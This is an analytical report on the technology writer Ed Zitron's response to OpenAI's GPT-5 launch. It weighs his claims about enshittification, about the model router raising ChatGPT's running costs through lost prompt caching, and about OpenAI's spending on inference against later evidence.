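# Ed Zitron's reaction to the GPT-5 launch in August 2025

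## The GPT-5 launch and what Zitron published about it

OpenAI released GPT-5, a family of language models, on 7 August 2025. About 700 million people were using its chatbot, ChatGPT, every week. For most of them, the release removed the older models and added a router, which picked a model for each message. Many users hated these changes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon brought back one of the older models, and the week after the launch he told reporters, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Fortune, 2025).

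Ed Zitron, an English technology writer, published his first response the day after the launch and wrote about it several more times that month. He cared less about whether GPT-5 was a good chatbot than about what the launch revealed about the finances of OpenAI and the AI industry.

### Who Zitron is

Zitron writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, which he started in 2020, and hosts the weekly podcast Better Offline. He also runs a public-relations agency, EZPR, and Scientific American introduces him as a PR executive who writes. The two jobs are a slightly odd combination, since his clients are mostly technology companies and some work in AI, as Longreads pointed out when recommending WIRED's October 2025 profile of him. His writing has still found a large audience. *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush, 2025) quotes the WIRED profile as saying that Better Offline had entered Spotify's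 top 20 technology podcasts.

By mid-2025 Zitron was a leading voice for the view that generative AI is a financial bubble. On 21 July 2025 he argued in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* that by the end of the year five large technology companies would have spent over $560 billion in two years to earn about $35 billion from AI. When the radio programme On the Media asked how he could be sure that a collapse was coming, he answered, "I feel it in my soul." GPT-5 came out two and a half weeks after the *Hater's Guide*, and Zitron made it part of the argument he had already set out.

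### What OpenAI released

Much of the later argument depends on two terms, tokens and inference. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. Inference means running a model to produce an answer, as opposed to training it. Each token takes computing power to process, so an answer that needs more tokens costs more to produce, all else being equal.

Reasoning models use a lot of tokens because they write out intermediate steps before answering. This helps with hard problems in mathematics or programming but is wasteful for easy ones. OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in September 2024, and other companies followed. In his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, Zitron cites an extreme example from the software developer Theo Browne: Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used 603 tokens in its reasoning mode to produce two words.

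Until August 2025, paying ChatGPT users chose from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, and had to know which were reasoning models and when one was worth the wait. OpenAI wanted to spare users this decision. OpenAI Academy wrote in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that with GPT-5, users "don't need to choose the 'right' model".

*Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's launch post, describes how this was supposed to work. A fast model answers most questions, and a slower reasoning model, "GPT-5 thinking", handles the harder ones. The router chooses between them for each message based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools needed and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on when users switch models, which answers they prefer and how often the answers are correct. Once a user reaches a usage limit,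 a smaller "mini" version of each model takes over. OpenAI said it planned to merge all of this into a single model "in the near future".

The name "GPT-5" covered several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the technical document that accompanied the release, lists six versions and the older model each one succeeded.

| GPT-5 version | Successor to | Role |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | Fast model for most questions |
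| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Smaller fast model, for users past their limit |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Reasoning model for harder questions |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Smaller reasoning model |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | Smallest and fastest reasoning model, for developers |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro | ChatGPT setting that gives gpt-5-thinking extra computing power, in parallel, for each answer |

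The day after the launch, Zitron wrote in *The Enshittification of Generative AI* that OpenAI's description of GPT-5 "sure sounds like two models to me, and not necessarily new ones". There were more than two, but his suspicion that they might not be new was understandable. OpenAI itself presented the new range as a one-for-one replacement of the old one, and Altman had said in February that GPT-5 would be a system combining much of OpenAI's existing technology, including o3.

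GPT-5 became the default model in ChatGPT for all signed-in users, replacing GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. Free users and most paying subscribers began to get it on the first day, and Enterprise and Edu customers were due to get it a week later. Free users who ran out of GPT-5 messages dropped to the mini version. Paying users could still select the reasoning model manually, and subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan also got the pro version.

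Developers instead reach OpenAI's models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model. They pay by the token. The API has no router, so developers choose the full-size reasoning model, the mini or the nano in each request. They can also set how much reasoning the model should do. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Zitron cites, counted four levels of reasoning.

In *How Does GPT-5 Work?*, Zitron uses "GPT-5" for the models and "ChatGPT-5" for ChatGPT as it stood after the launch, with its router and its menu of "Auto", "Fast", "Thinking" and "Thinking Mini". The distinction is useful because a company that builds its own software on GPT-5 doesn't use the router, so any problem with the router's cost or choice of model affects only ChatGPT-5.

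### The long wait and the launch presentation

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, almost two and a half years before GPT-5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*, GPT-4 was so clearly better than its predecessor that people began to use "GPT-5", which didn't exist yet, as shorthand for whatever the next great jump in AI would be.

GPT-5 was delayed repeatedly. OpenAI had first expected to launch it in summer 2024, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 rollout proves product marketing still matters*. Late that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that the project was behind schedule and had taken several training runs at around half a billion dollars each, a figure Zitron would often repeat. In April 2025, Altman announced a further delay, and OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in the meantime. Both went to the top of the performance rankings, according to DeepLearning.AI's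 *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. Because of the delay, paying users had by August spent months with reasoning models better than anything available when GPT-4 came out, which made them harder for GPT-5 to impress.

Altman did little to lower expectations. Shortly before the launch, he said on the comedian Theo Von's podcast that GPT-5 had scared him, and he compared the moment to one in which scientists ask themselves what they have done. Zitron (2025), in *Monologue: The Agony Of GPT-5*, responded in roughly the tone of "that's a bloody good question, Sammy". On launch day, Altman promised "superpower on demand" and likened GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* (2025).

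During the livestreamed launch presentation, OpenAI showed a bar graph on which a lower score had the taller bar. Futurism reports that the graph made GPT-5's score of 52.8 look better than an earlier model's higher score. Viewers noticed at once, and the phrase "chart crime" spread. Altman admitted to "a mega chart screwup", and OpenAI corrected the graphs in its written announcement. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports Altman's explanation that "people were working late and were very tired".

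Zitron mentioned the faulty charts in his first post, as did nearly everybody. Such charts are poor evidence of a model's quality, but they damaged the launch because they were meant to show the large improvement OpenAI had claimed. The router also malfunctioned in the first days, so some users formed their opinion of GPT-5 while the system was sending their questions to the wrong model.

### What Zitron published, in order

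Five pieces from August 2025 carry Zitron's reaction.

- 8 August, *The Enshittification of Generative AI* (newsletter, partly public). Zitron accuses OpenAI of cutting back what ChatGPT subscribers get for their money, and places this in an industry-wide pattern of price rises and tighter limits.
- 15 August, *The Agony Of GPT-5* (podcast monologue, free). Zitron turns to the users who were mourning GPT-4o and tries to explain their anger, likening them to the fans of an online game whose makers have changed the rules.
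- Mid-August, *How Does GPT-5 Work?* (newsletter, partly public). Zitron reports, from a source at an infrastructure provider, that the router may have made ChatGPT costlier to run. A podcast version followed, Better Offline's *How GPT-5 Actually Works*, billed as an exclusive.
- 25 August, *How To Argue With An AI Booster* (newsletter, free). In this 16,000-word guide to rebutting AI enthusiasts, Where's Your Ed At readers got the broadest of Zitron's arguments: that the companies building language models had hit "a wall of diminishing returns".
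- Late August, *AI Bubble 2027* (newsletter, partly public). Zitron (2025), in *AI Bubble 2027*, lists the "embarrassing launch of GPT-5" among the signs that the bubble was nearing its end, and sets out the events that he expected to burst it.

Zitron could not have published *How Does GPT-5 Work?* before 13 August, because he wrote it partly in response to an article the research firm SemiAnalysis published that day, *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*. In that article, Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) called the router the real news of the launch and a way for OpenAI to make money from people who pay nothing. On 25 August the feed reader Bored Reading showed Zitron's reply as a week old, which puts its publication between 13 and 18 August. The podcast version probably came out after 21 August, since Better Offline's episode list up to that day does not include it.

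*AI Bubble 2027* is harder to date. Zitron wrote in it that he had reported on the router "last week", which would suggest about 22 August, but Bored Reading showed the post as two days old on 29 August. It may have come out before or after the guide to arguing with boosters, though the order doesn't affect the argument.

The paywall is a bigger problem. Zitron sells a premium subscription for $7 a month, and three of the five pieces are premium posts with a free opening. This matters little for the posts on enshittification and on the bubble, because their openings are long and state the full thesis. It matters more for *How Does GPT-5 Work?*, the only piece based on Zitron's own reporting. The free part explains the mechanism at some length and says where his source works, but gives no name or measurements. Zitron also concedes there that OpenAI probably meant the router to save money,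 which is relevant because about a week earlier he had accused the company of putting users on the cheapest model it could.

Zitron covers a great deal of ground in these pieces, from the revenues of rival AI companies to the failings of the technology press. On GPT-5 itself he makes three claims:

1. OpenAI was making ChatGPT worse for its users in order to save money, a process for which Zitron borrowed the writer Cory Doctorow's word "enshittification".
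2. The router had made ChatGPT more expensive to run, at times using more than twice as many tokens per question as before.
3. Language models had stopped making worthwhile progress, and their makers, being "out of ideas", could improve them only by having them burn more tokens.

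## Was it enshittification? Zitron on the user backlash

### The backlash and OpenAI's retreat

Complaints filled r/ChatGPT, the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, almost as soon as GPT-5 came out. OpenAI had removed the older models without warning, and work that people had built around them no longer ran as before. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* describes professionals who woke up to broken document pipelines and could seek help only from Reddit and a customer-service email address.

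Other users felt they had lost a companion. In Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, the technology journalist Casey Newton quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author called the launch "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history". The author wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life.

Some of the anger had a technical cause. The day after the launch, Altman said the "autoswitcher" (the router) had been out of action "for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers escaped most of the trouble because they choose their models directly and, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly*, could still use the old ones through the API.

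OpenAI gave way quickly. In the same statement, Altman promised that subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, could keep using GPT-4o and would get double the GPT-5 limits. He also said ChatGPT would make it clearer which model was answering. Within a week, paying users had GPT-4o back in their main menu and everyone could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes, as Neowin's *ChatGPT brings back GPT-4o, boosts limits after GPT-5 rollout backlash* reported. Free users did not get GPT-4o back.

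### What Doctorow means by enshittification

Zitron published his diagnosis on 8 August, while OpenAI was still announcing the first of these concessions. Doctorow had coined "enshittification" in 2022, and he set out the process in a post on his blog, Pluralistic's *Tiktok's enshittification*, the following January. It has three stages:

1. The platform is good to its users, often at a loss, until they would find it hard to leave.
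2. It treats those users worse in order to benefit its business customers, such as sellers, publishers and advertisers, until they depend on it too.
3. It squeezes the business customers as well and keeps the value for itself.

Doctorow adds, "Then, they die". Amazon is one of his examples. It sold goods below cost and locked shoppers in with Prime, then attracted outside sellers with low commissions. By 2023, he wrote, it was taking more than 45% of each sale price from those sellers in fees and filling its search results with ads. The process depends on a platform that sits between two groups and can exploit each group's need for the other.

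Zitron's version is looser and leaves out business customers. He describes platforms that "start out burning money" on an unlimited service to attract users, then try to stem their own losses by degrading the service for those same users and moving features to more expensive plans.

In a 2024 essay for the Financial Times, Doctorow wrote that "it's fine with me" if people use "enshittification" to mean only that things are getting worse. But under his own version, ChatGPT's users should lose out to some other group of customers, whereas under Zitron's they should face higher prices and tighter limits.

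The versions also differ on lock-in. Doctorow's platforms can mistreat people because those people are stuck. Zitron argues in the same post that AI companies "have yet to establish truly essential products", and he expects their popularity to fade once prices reflect costs. If he is right, customers can leave, and what he describes is closer to the end of an introductory offer than to enshittification in Doctorow's sense.

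### Was OpenAI squeezing its subscribers?

The removal of the old models was the most visible part of Zitron's case. By his count, Plus and Team subscribers went from six models to two, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, not AGI but capable of generating software on demand* confirms that subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could keep the older models for another 60 days.

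OpenAI had a respectable reason for shortening the model menu. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman called the old menu a "very confusing mess" at a press briefing, and most people who had to choose between o4-mini and o4-mini-high would agree. But the customers who paid most got to keep the long menu, which is odd if it was only a nuisance. Zitron was right that OpenAI had made choice a premium feature, though this lasted less than a week.

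His numbers on usage limits were also correct at launch. Plus subscribers could previously send hundreds of messages a day to OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. With GPT-5, they got 200 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking, or fewer than 30 a day. They could also send 80 messages every three hours to ordinary GPT-5 and ask it to "think", but Zitron doubted that this would give them OpenAI's best reasoning model.

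Within days OpenAI raised the cap from 200 to 3,000 messages a week, about 430 a day, which is roughly what Zitron says subscribers had before. OpenAI called this a "temporary increase" on its website, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, so the original cap may well have been what the company wanted to provide. Even so, OpenAI multiplied the allowance by fifteen while it was short of computing power, which it would hardly have done if saving money had been its overriding aim.

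Zitron's account fits free users worst. He wrote that OpenAI was "arbitrarily moving free users to a cheaper model". TechBriefly's *OpenAI launches GPT-5 for all ChatGPT users* (2025) reported that the launch gave them a reasoning model for the first time, though Altman's figures suggest that a few were already using one. Beebom's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, Makes It Free for All ChatGPT Users* reported that full reasoning would reach free users only slowly. But the launch was still an improvement for most of them, because they had never used a reasoning model.

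Zitron also thought OpenAI was using GPT-5's router to save money, "likely putting you on the cheapest model whenever it can", and he repeated the accusation a week later. The suspicion was reasonable, because OpenAI decided what counted as the best model for a question, paid for the answer, and at first didn't show users which model had written it. But people's bad experiences in the first days don't show whether he was right, because a broken router and one designed to save money would both have given them weak answers to hard questions. Use of reasoning models also rose sharply after the launch, which would be surprising if the router had been built mainly to avoid them.

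Zitron also pointed to OpenAI's new offer of "priority processing" to developers, a faster and more reliable service at nearly double the usual API price. Previously, only large corporate customers could buy it. Zitron could see "only one reason to do this": OpenAI planned to let the ordinary service get worse, or knew that a shortage of capacity would force it to. He gave no measurements of slower service. A company can sell a faster service without slowing its ordinary one, as delivery firms do, so the new pricing alone is weak evidence for his claim.

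The shortage was real. Altman said API traffic had about doubled within 24 hours of the launch. The following week, as Zitron told his podcast listeners, Altman said that for a couple of months OpenAI would prioritise paying ChatGPT users over API demand beyond its existing commitments. Zitron took this as a sign that developers who didn't pay extra would suffer, and some may have. But OpenAI was rationing computing power in favour of its subscribers over its business customers, which is the reverse of Doctorow's second stage.

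The best evidence for Zitron's broader point came from other companies. Google and xAI were selling plans at $249.99 and $300 a month. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had announced weekly limits from 28 August on Claude Code, its programming tool, after some subscribers had used computing worth up to a hundred times their subscription price at API rates. Flat monthly fees did not cover the cost of serving the heaviest users, and AI companies were starting to address this. That makes a cost motive at OpenAI plausible, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT as a whole got worse.

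### Players of a dying game

A week after the post on enshittification, Zitron (2025) tried a different explanation of the anger in *The Agony Of GPT-5*. He argues that most users never had a clear idea of why they were using ChatGPT. For nearly three years, their bosses and the press had told them that AI was the future and that they would fall behind without it. OpenAI never explained what ChatGPT was for, so people came to it partly to find out why they were there, and made up their own reasons to care about it.

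Zitron compares these users to players of a live-service game, an online game that its makers keep changing after release. He credits the comparison to a Bluesky user. Players spend months on such a game and get used to its quirks, so a change to the rules feels like a theft of their time. Once they distrust the makers, they see malice in every update. In Zitron's view, GPT-4o "wasn't good so much as it was an investment of time". By removing it overnight, OpenAI showed users that it could wipe out that investment whenever it liked.

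Zitron also sympathizes with the users he mocks. Some had said GPT-5 was wearing the skin of their dead friend, and one described GPT-4.5 as their only friend. He tells listeners they can make fun of these people if they want, but that "this is actually genuinely sad", because people are lonely enough to want to talk to a chatbot.

The comparison with games helps explain why some users insisted that the GPT-4o OpenAI brought back wasn't the same model, which cost-cutting can't explain. They said it had "lost its soul", or that it was really GPT-5, while others in the same threads found no difference. Zitron suspected a placebo effect, and that seems the most likely explanation, because people who have just lost trust in a company will look for tricks.

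Zitron goes too far, though, in claiming that users could not say what they had liked, because many could. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that the subscribers who asked for GPT-4o back had named its warmth, its conversational style and its help with creative ideas. The professionals whose pipelines broke also knew what they had lost.

Zitron's two explanations are also in some tension. If OpenAI was degrading ChatGPT, users were angry because they had lost something of value, but if they had only grown used to a product with no clear purpose, much of the loss was imagined. Each explanation was probably true of some users, but in that case the number of complaints on Reddit is weak evidence that ChatGPT had got worse.

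### Newton's milder reading

Newton shared Zitron's suspicion about costs. In Platformer, he assumed that platforms would steer people to "the cheapest option whenever they can", and he thought users had no reason to trust OpenAI to choose for them. But he didn't think the product was dying.

One lesson was that AI companies should give people at least several months to move off an old model, unless it poses a risk of catastrophic harm. Another was that they should let users control which model they get, or at least show them which one is answering. Newton liked OpenAI's plan to show this, because someone who sees the fast model handle a hard question well may stop asking for the slow one. His last lesson was that users hate change. People on the Google Docs team had told him this was why the product seemed to gain only about one new feature a year. ChatGPT had grown to a similar scale, and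 he thought OpenAI could take the fury almost as "a badge of honor".

Newton expected the backlash to subside soon, while Zitron told his listeners that AI was on a "downward spiral". Newton was right on the narrow question of whether users would stay. By October 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, up from about 700 million at the launch.

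### GPT-4o's retirement and the arrival of ads

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, six months after its first attempt. This time the company gave notice, as it had promised in August, but only two weeks. Business customers could keep using the model in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still use it through the API.

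OpenAI said that just 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably makes the model look less popular than it was, since free users couldn't choose it. Even 0.1% of 700 million users would be 700,000 people. But GPT-4o's retirement is weak evidence for Zitron's argument. Software companies routinely drop old versions, and OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day. It had replaced GPT-5 with newer models that it had tried to make warmer in response to the complaints.

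Advertising matters more. OpenAI announced its plans for ads on 16 January 2026 and began showing them to some American users on 9 February, as Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported. Adults see them on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US, but not on Plus or the more expensive plans. By October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which covered over 80 countries.

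Zitron had considered this possibility well before GPT-5. Carrigan (2024), in *Ads and the enshittification of AI*, quotes him warning that an advertising business would need heavy investment up front, and that nobody knew what OpenAI could charge. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December 2026 that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That rate followed the Cyber Monday shopping peak and was up from $2 billion before the holidays.

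ChatGPT now has advertisers, the second group of customers that Doctorow's theory requires and that it lacked in August 2025. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that the ads fit the theory. So far they fit this precondition better than the theory's second stage, in which users lose out for the advertisers' benefit. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads don't influence answers and that advertisers never see conversations, although the system uses people's past chats to choose which ads they get. Such promises can weaken over time. Doctorow points out that Google's founders built a search engine funded by advertising after writing in 1998 that such engines would be biased towards advertisers.

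Doctorow doubts that squeezing customers can rescue AI companies, and he cites Zitron on how bad their finances are. "This really isn't the kind of thing you fix by price gouging", he says in PC Pro's *The enshittification of AI begins* (2026). Free users can turn off the ads, but OpenAI then gives them fewer messages a day. That detail does match what Zitron described in August 2025.

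## Did the router make ChatGPT more expensive to run?

Evidence that emerged after Zitron's reporting suggests that the router did add to OpenAI's costs, mainly because it sent more questions to reasoning models. Zitron had assumed on 8 August that the router saved OpenAI money. About a week later he reported that it might be raising costs, but he gave a different reason.

### The case that routing saves money

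Doug and colleagues made the fullest case for savings in their SemiAnalysis article of 13 August, where they compared two questions. "Why is the sky blue?" is easy and has no commercial value, so the router can send it to a mini model that answers without reasoning, at close to the cost of a web search. A request for the best local drink-driving lawyer could be worth thousands of dollars to the lawyer who gets the client. They imagined ChatGPT spending $50 on computing for that request, contacting several lawyers and earning a referral fee.

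Some of the people Goldman interviewed for Fortune also thought routing made economic sense. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said it lets a company keep using older models for facts that rarely change, so the money spent training them isn't wasted. But he warned that a good router could be as hard to build as Amazon's recommendation system, which took years. *Why are people excited about the GPT-5 router?*, a reply to SemiAnalysis on the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, objects that the technique was old, since ChatGPT had long passed image requests to a separate model. It concludes that the router could hardly be the key to making money from free users.

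SemiAnalysis's example also fits poorly with OpenAI's description of the router. OpenAI says the router chooses between the fast model and the reasoning model, and that mini models take over only when a user reaches a limit. On this point, Zitron had good grounds to doubt that the article described GPT-5 correctly.

### What Zitron reported

Zitron had one unnamed source, at an infrastructure provider, who knew how the system was built. From their discussions he concluded that ChatGPT-5 was "potentially more expensive to run than previous models" and could at times use "upwards of double the tokens per query". His explanation has five steps:

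1. ChatGPT gives each model a "static prompt", a set of hidden instructions that begins with something like "You are ChatGPT". Different models get different instructions.
2. Older versions of ChatGPT put the static prompt first and the user's message after it.
3. The router has to read the message before it can choose a model, so ChatGPT-5 has to put the message first.
4. Any message may lead the router to pick a new model or tool, which then needs a fresh static prompt.
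5. OpenAI therefore can't cache the static prompts, and has to process them again on every turn, whichever mode the user has selected.

In the free part of the post, Zitron doesn't separate what the source told him from what he worked out himself. He also asked readers who had tried caching with GPT-5 through the API to get in touch, so he was still collecting evidence when he published.

### How prompt caching works

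A language model doesn't remember earlier messages by itself. Each time the user writes something, ChatGPT has to give the model the conversation so far, along with the static prompt. Caching avoids most of the repeated work:

1. As the model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results for each token, known as key-value states. It refers back to them when it reads later tokens and writes its answer.
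2. The states for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. They stay valid as long as the beginning of the prompt stays the same.
3. The system stores these states for a limited time.
4. When another request arrives, the system looks for the longest stored beginning that matches exactly. The model reuses those states and processes only the rest.

A change near the start of a prompt therefore prevents the cached work for everything after it from being reused. According to OpenAI's current guide for developers, a prompt to its API begins with OpenAI's hidden instructions, followed by the descriptions of any tools, the developer's instructions and finally the conversation. OpenAI advises developers to put material that doesn't change first.

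Caching became more valuable with GPT-5. When OpenAI introduced caching in its API, it charged half the normal input price for cached input to GPT-4o, but for GPT-5 it charged a tenth.

### Does a router have to defeat caching?

Zitron is right that ChatGPT-5 would lose the cached static prompt if it put each new message at the front of the prompt, but the router doesn't require that order. The router can read the message in a separate request and choose a model, and ChatGPT can then build that model's prompt in the usual order, with the static prompt first. Zitron thinks the router is probably another language model, which would have its own prompt. Because so many people use ChatGPT, each model's static prompt could stay in the cache almost permanently.

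Changing models during a chat does take extra computation, because one model can't use the states that another has calculated. The new model has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. This could happen at any point in a chat, because "routing happens on a per-message basis", according to Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's guide also lends some support to Zitron's point about tools. Tool descriptions come before the conversation in the prompt, so changing them forces the model to process the conversation again. Changing the reasoning effort can do the same, because it can alter the hidden instructions. OpenAI has since let developers make both changes by adding to the end of the prompt instead.

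So Zitron was right that switching models and tools mid-conversation wastes computing power. But ChatGPT doesn't have to switch on every turn, and there is little reason to switch when a user has already selected "Fast" or "Thinking".

His figure is also flawed, because losing the cache makes tokens more expensive to process but doesn't double their number. Caching doesn't change how many tokens a prompt contains, and OpenAI still counts cached tokens towards developers' usage limits.

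If the source really saw twice as many tokens, something else must have caused most of the increase. The most likely cause is reasoning, though the router might also have been processing long conversations a second time. Zitron suspected that ChatGPT sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and combined the answers, which would also use more tokens, but he couldn't confirm it. The source may instead have meant that the cost had doubled, which the loss of caching could explain.

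These objections rest on how caching generally works, and the guide covers the API, not ChatGPT. OpenAI may have built ChatGPT less sensibly, and someone at an infrastructure provider might know that.

### What one message might cost

To compare the effects of caching and reasoning on cost, suppose a static prompt has 5,000 tokens, the conversation so far has 3,000, the new message has 100 and the answer has 500. These numbers are invented but plausible. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) listed launch prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which include reasoning tokens. OpenAI charged $0.125 per million for cached input.

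| Case | Total tokens | Cost in cents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Static prompt and conversation both cached | 8,600 | 0.61 |
| Change of model: static prompt cached, conversation not | 8,600 | 0.95 |
| Conversation cached, static prompt not | 8,600 | 1.18 |
| Nothing cached | 8,600 | 1.51 |
| Both cached, plus 2,000 reasoning tokens | 10,600 | 2.61 |

Changing the model raises the cost by about half. Reprocessing the static prompt, the waste Zitron describes, nearly doubles it, and losing the cache entirely multiplies it by 2.5. But 2,000 reasoning tokens multiply it by more than four, even when caching works perfectly. How often the router chose the reasoning model could therefore matter more than whether it broke the cache.

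The router could be very cheap. At the per-token price of GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the API, reading the message and the conversation would add less than 0.02 cents. SemiAnalysis was also right that small models can save a lot of money. GPT-5 mini could answer the same message for 0.30 cents with nothing cached, which is half what full-size GPT-5 would cost with everything cached.

Zitron claimed that ChatGPT-5 might cost more than previous models, but the prices count against this. GPT-4o's input tokens cost twice as much as GPT-5's, before any discount for caching. At the prices OpenAI listed when it introduced caching, the same message to GPT-4o would have cost 1.53 cents with everything cached, about as much as with GPT-5 and nothing cached.

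But prices aren't the same as costs, as Zitron insists in Where's Your Ed At. OpenAI sets its prices partly in response to competitors, and he points out that it cut o3's price almost immediately after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The example is a fair guide to OpenAI's costs only if its prices roughly follow them.

### More reasoning for more people

Three days after the launch, Altman said that 7% of free users were now using reasoning models each day, compared with under 1% before. Among Plus subscribers, the share had more than tripled, to 24%. Willison (2025) thought the figures showed how few people had ever used the old menu to switch away from GPT-4o. The router was now making that choice for them, and it often chose the more expensive model.

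The figures count people, not messages, and some of the increase may have been curiosity in the first days. OpenAI also found that GPT-5 used 22% fewer output tokens than o3, the reasoning model it replaced, on a test of real programming problems with both set to high reasoning effort. Someone who already used o3 for everything may therefore have become cheaper to serve. But most people had been using GPT-4o, which didn't reason, and an answer from GPT-5 Thinking could easily use more than twice as many tokens as one from GPT-4o.

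In *How Does GPT-5 Work?*, Zitron imagined that OpenAI had added the router "with the intention of cost-saving", but reported that it raised costs. On 25 August he again called it an attempt to moderate costs, and noted that Altman was boasting about the growing use of reasoning models. OpenAI could have intended the router to save money even if it had the opposite effect. It may have hoped to save on easy questions and then spent more than it saved on hard ones. Or it may have wanted to give people better answers and accepted the cost.

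### Was OpenAI walking away from its API?

Zitron also concluded from the router that ChatGPT-5 was already straining OpenAI's capacity, so much that the launch "feels like OpenAI is walking away from its API entirely". As evidence, he noted that OpenAI had mentioned the API in the first paragraph of its GPT-4o announcement but not at all in its GPT-5 announcement.

Zitron was looking at the wrong announcement. On the same day, OpenAI published a separate, long post about GPT-5 for developers. In it, OpenAI introduced a setting for the length of answers and a new "minimal" level of reasoning, and confirmed that GPT-5 in the API supported prompt caching. Developers could also use ChatGPT's non-reasoning model through the API, although Zitron had written that the API offered none of ChatGPT's associated models.

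Developer demand had also jumped at the launch. OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers priority for a time, but it was still releasing new models through the API in late 2026.

### What happened to the router

OpenAI soon began to move part of the router's job into the models. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1, whose fast model, Instant, could decide when to reason. The router still chose between Instant and the full reasoning model (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*). When the fast model can reason, there is less need to switch the conversation to another model, so this approach should also preserve more of the cache.

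On 11 December, four months after the launch, OpenAI stopped automatically routing free and Go users to its reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, these users would get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking". OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice".

Others gave different reasons for the rollback. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a WIRED report in which a source said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that sending more questions to expensive models cost OpenAI money. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience, and that it might restore automatic routing for them once the technology improved.

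Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues more bluntly that OpenAI was counting on many free users not to notice which model they were getting.

OpenAI never gave cost as its reason, but it removed automatic routing for people who paid little or nothing and kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers, as one would expect if cost mattered. This is good evidence for Zitron's conclusion that the router made ChatGPT more expensive to run. It doesn't support his explanation that caching was the problem, because that would have affected paying users too. In March 2026, automatic switching became a setting in a configuration menu for paying users, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).

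The change also weakened SemiAnalysis's theory that making money from free users depended on the router. OpenAI removed the router for free and Go users, and two months later began showing them ads. SemiAnalysis's prediction about shopping was more accurate, since by late November 2025 Americans could buy from some Shopify merchants inside ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI spent on inference

If the router doubled the cost of many answers, the increase might be visible in OpenAI's spending. In November 2025, Zitron published *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, which reports OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for inference, based on documents he had seen. The figures cover seven quarters, including the one in which GPT-5 came out.

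| Quarter of 2025 | Inference spending at Microsoft | Increase on previous quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| January–March | $2.075 billion | 41% |
| April–June | $2.947 billion | 42% |
| July–September | $3.648 billion | 24% |

Spending rose by $701 million in the quarter of the launch, the smallest percentage increase in the series. If ChatGPT had suddenly become twice as expensive to run, one would expect an unusually large increase. The figures don't rule out a smaller rise in running costs, because GPT-5 was available for only about 55 days of the quarter, and the total includes the API but excludes any computing power OpenAI bought from other companies. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* notes that neither company had officially confirmed the figures.

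Zitron used the documents to argue more broadly that inference was costing OpenAI more than it earned. Altman had told reporters in mid-August that OpenAI was "profitable on inference". Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* rejects this, citing Microsoft disclosures that showed OpenAI lost $12 billion between July and September. But that total includes research and training, so it can't show whether inference alone made money.

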